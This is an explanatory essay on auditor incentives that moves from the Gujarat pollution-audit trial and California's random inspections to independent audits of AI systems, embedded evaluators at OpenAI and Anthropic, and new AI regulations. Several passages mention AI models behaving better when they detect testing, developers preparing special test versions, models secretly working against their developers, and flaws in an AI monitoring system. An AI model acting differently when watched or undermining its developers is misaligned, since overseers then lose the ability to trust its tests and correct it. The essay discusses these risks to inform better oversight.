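Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

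*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that many auditors seem to have invented their readings. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

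### Four changes to the audit

The trial covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 240 of them kept the old system and 233 had a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
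4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the trial.

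Some false reporting continued. The clearest sign of invented data was a cluster of readings at 75% to 100% of the legal limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Particle readings just under the limit | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have achieved much alone, since an unchecked auditor can take the extra money and still invent the readings.

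### Less pollution from the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be very small. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

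The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because a truthful report was much more likely to bring them severe punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where readings were up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where they were above ten times the limit.

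The size of the effect depends partly on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They consider the high readings genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average.

The trial compared two kinds of audit and had no group without audits. It provides good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can reduce harm, but it doesn't show that the old audits achieved anything. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat later wrote random assignment and rechecks into its rules, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

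### California's random inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26% (Levine 2012, congressional testimony of the same title). The effect seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or closed more often.

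Random selection matters here because about half of American safety inspections follow a complaint or an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to look more dangerous than others. Injuries also usually fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector visits. An online shop that had its AI refund agent audited after a month with a record number of wrongful refunds could mistake a return to normal for the effect of the audit.

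Levine and colleagues also had to account for better record-keeping, which can increase recorded harm after an inspection, as it can after an audit of an AI agent. In the late 1980s, recorded injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. The researchers therefore counted workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives employers no new reason to record those differently.

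Levine presented the study to Congress as a randomised trial, but the Department of Labor's evidence review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, classes it as non-experimental. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew firms to inspect, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. Some of the uninspected firms might have been on that list. The Department rates the causal evidence as "moderate". That seems fair, though the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

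The inspectors were public officials enforcing the law, and the firms had neither chosen nor paid them. The study is therefore evidence for independent inspection, but provides little evidence about audits that a company buys for itself. It covered only single-site firms in hazardous industries, each with at least ten employees.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably applies best to AI audits. An AI auditor who hopes for another contract has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. A lenient auditor might choose an easier test, accept a narrower scope or describe a serious fault in milder words, without committing the kind of fraud that Delve's accuser alleges. In a survey of audit systems in other fields, *Outsider Oversight* found that whether an auditor is private or public usually determines whether the audited company pays.

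AI audits are harder to recheck than factory inspections. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but an AI agent's replies vary, and its supplier may have changed it since the first audit. Even two honest teams can find different faults. If each team independently finds 60% of the faults in the shop's refund agent, 36% of the faults will appear in both teams' reports and 48% in only one. If the second team misses a fault that the first reported, that isn't evidence of dishonesty.

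It would be fairer to have the second team rerun a sample of the first auditor's own tests on a stored copy of the agent. Suppose an auditor gains $G$ by inventing results, the chance of a recheck is $q$, and a recheck exposes the invention with probability $c$. An auditor who cares only about money will do the work if the cost $L$ of exposure satisfies

$$q\,c\,L > G.$$

If an auditor saves $5,000 by inventing results and a fifth of audits are rechecked, getting caught must cost the auditor more than $25,000 to deter this when rechecks catch every case, and more than $50,000 when they catch only half. Rechecks of AI audits would therefore need to be more frequent than in Gujarat, or the penalties heavier, to have the same effect.

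Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, but Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Many of their staff have worked with people at the companies they assess. METR, for example, has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with them. Auditors also need time to learn a complex system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases.

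Random assignment can make an auditor less lenient, but it doesn't give the auditor more skill or access. It also won't reduce harm if a bad report has no consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest factories faced closure, whereas New York's hiring law lets employers ignore a poor audit result, and the city has enforced the law weakly.

Advance notice can distort both factory audits and AI tests. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits, so a factory could run its filters on the day. The engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced. An AI developer could similarly prepare a special version for a test. A model can also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, without anyone at the company intending it. Unannounced tests of the version that customers use would address the use of special versions, and might reduce the effect of evaluation awareness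 if they resembled ordinary work.

The Gujarat trial can't be repeated with the developers of the most advanced models because there are too few of them. A trial with thousands of suppliers of ordinary agents would be more suitable, since detecting even a halving of a 10% yearly risk takes about 435 agents per group. An insurer could choose the auditors at random and pay them from premiums. If AIUC ran such a trial, someone else should analyse the insurance claims, because AIUC would profit from a result that favoured its certificate.

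### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have begun to let *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work within the company, examine models before release and how staff develop them. These evaluators could answer questions that a test of the finished product can't. However, the companies still choose them, as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors under the usual system.

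Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays it directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and speak with staff. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A critical report could therefore endanger that business as well as Accenture's evaluation fee.

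A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. That rule would exclude Accenture unless it gave up such business, but would still let a company choose and pay its evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

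OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the organisations' tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
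| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success | One training run; a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

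OpenAI picked all four assessors, and in many cases it can also approve their team members and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but acknowledges that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Central funding could end METR's dependence on that free use, but METR would still need the companies' permission to see their unreleased models.

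Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

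These terms give Apollo more freedom than METR had in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. For its recent assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary but kept final approval. Readers of either report need to know who approved the final text, because a mild conclusion could reflect the evidence or the editing.

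Critics object most strongly to the limits on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

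OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The current agreements may be a reasonable start, but they do not provide the access Altman promised. As thezvi also points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a central task of an ordinary audit.

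In Gujarat, engineers checked the auditors' work, but the agreements include no similar check. Giving outsiders access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will confirm flaws are fixed. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during an earlier review but had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

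Gujarat's auditors were able to take accurate readings, so better incentives were enough to improve many of their reports. An AI evaluator may want to report accurately but be unable to see the relevant messages or question the right person. An AI version of the Gujarat design would therefore also need a public body, or a contract the company can't easily change, to guarantee access.

### Grading how far to trust an audit

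Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company provides and examines the whole company, whereas lower-level audits mainly support conclusions about a particular system.

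- **AAL-1** is an audit of a system over a limited period. It represents the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's own statements and considers risks across the company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** requires still more independent checking. Brundage and colleagues do not consider it feasible yet.
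- **AAL-4** involves continuous checking that could rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

An AAL-1 auditor of the refund agent might test version 3.1 for three weeks and accept the supplier's word that the shop runs the same version. An AAL-2 auditor might also inspect release records and interview the engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would need to be able to detect if the supplier had prepared a better-behaved copy for the test.

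A high level makes an audit's findings more credible, but it does not mean that the system is safe. An AAL-2 audit could find that the agent pays almost any refund a customer demands. Buyers could easily misread the level as a safety score, especially if suppliers advertise it without the findings.

The highest level mainly concerns deception by the company, while the deception in Gujarat came from the auditors. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues separately call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or AIUC, which could gain business if more companies commissioned such audits.

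OpenAI's new agreements show why a single grade could be hard to assign. Apollo will see non-public training data and monitoring records, which goes beyond testing a finished model, so AAL-1 might understate the depth of its work. But AAL-2 would exaggerate the breadth, because the assessment covers a few questions about subversion rather than the company's risks as a whole.

No study has tested whether higher-level audits prevent more incidents. The levels would make such a study easier, since researchers could compare a three-week test with an examination of the whole company instead of treating them as the same kind of audit.

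### The rules now arriving

Most of the new rules leave the choice of auditor to the developer. One is the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that executives of six companies signed in September 2026. OpenAI cites the Accord as one reason for its November agreements, so a company can choose its own assessors, negotiate terms with each separately, and present this as honouring the pledge. What the public learns then depends on those terms.

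Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have annual independent audits from 2028. The developer still hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Like a SOC 2 report, the audit covers compliance with rules, so a developer could pass even if its agents caused more incidents than before.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it does not require an audit. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised, combined figures from 2027. Those figures could show a trend, but without company names nobody could compare developers that had outside evaluations with those that didn't. The law also focuses on catastrophic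 risks, so the figures would not include a refund agent's ordinary mistakes.

The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports, so developers again decide for themselves. The Act does require providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Researchers could use those reports only if the office released detailed enough counts.

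Some information about incidents may instead reach the public through the courts. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the figure of 80 is given without a total from which to calculate a rate.

#### Whether a before-and-after comparison will be possible

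Illinois has time to collect incident data before its audits start in 2028. Researchers would then need enough incidents to distinguish an improvement from ordinary variation. Suppose audits reduce yearly incidents to a fraction $r$ of their earlier number, use stays constant and incidents are independent. Under the usual conventions, the number needed in the year before the audits is roughly

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+r)}{(1-r)^2}.$$

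Researchers would need about 220 incidents in the year before to detect a fall of a quarter ($r = 0.75$), and about 47 to detect a halving. If California's 80 alleged incidents had all occurred in one year, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 40% or more. They would probably miss the effect of an audit that prevented one incident in ten, though such an audit would be valuable.

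Growing use could hide a large improvement. If audits cut the incident rate per task by a quarter while use doubled, incidents would rise from 220 to 330. Developers would therefore have to publish the number of tasks their agents performed, counted the same way each year. A new reporting duty could also increase the recorded total, as better logs did at American factories. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by using insurance claims, and the shop could similarly use its payment provider's refund records, which exist whether or not an auditor has visited.

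A before-and-after comparison would not rule out other explanations. If all large developers start audits in 2028 and incidents then fall, the cause could be a new generation of models released that year. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, but probably very few companies are close enough to it.

Voluntary schemes are also hard to evaluate, a problem Levine described to Congress. Members of a voluntary American workplace safety programme had injury rates far below their industry average, but they needed a low rate to join and stay in. If an AI scheme admitted only developers with few incidents, its members would look safe even if membership had no effect.

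A government or insurer could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which suppliers of ordinary agents to audit first, because the suppliers audited first and those audited later would go through the same changes in models and press attention. If it also assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, suppliers could not choose a lenient one.
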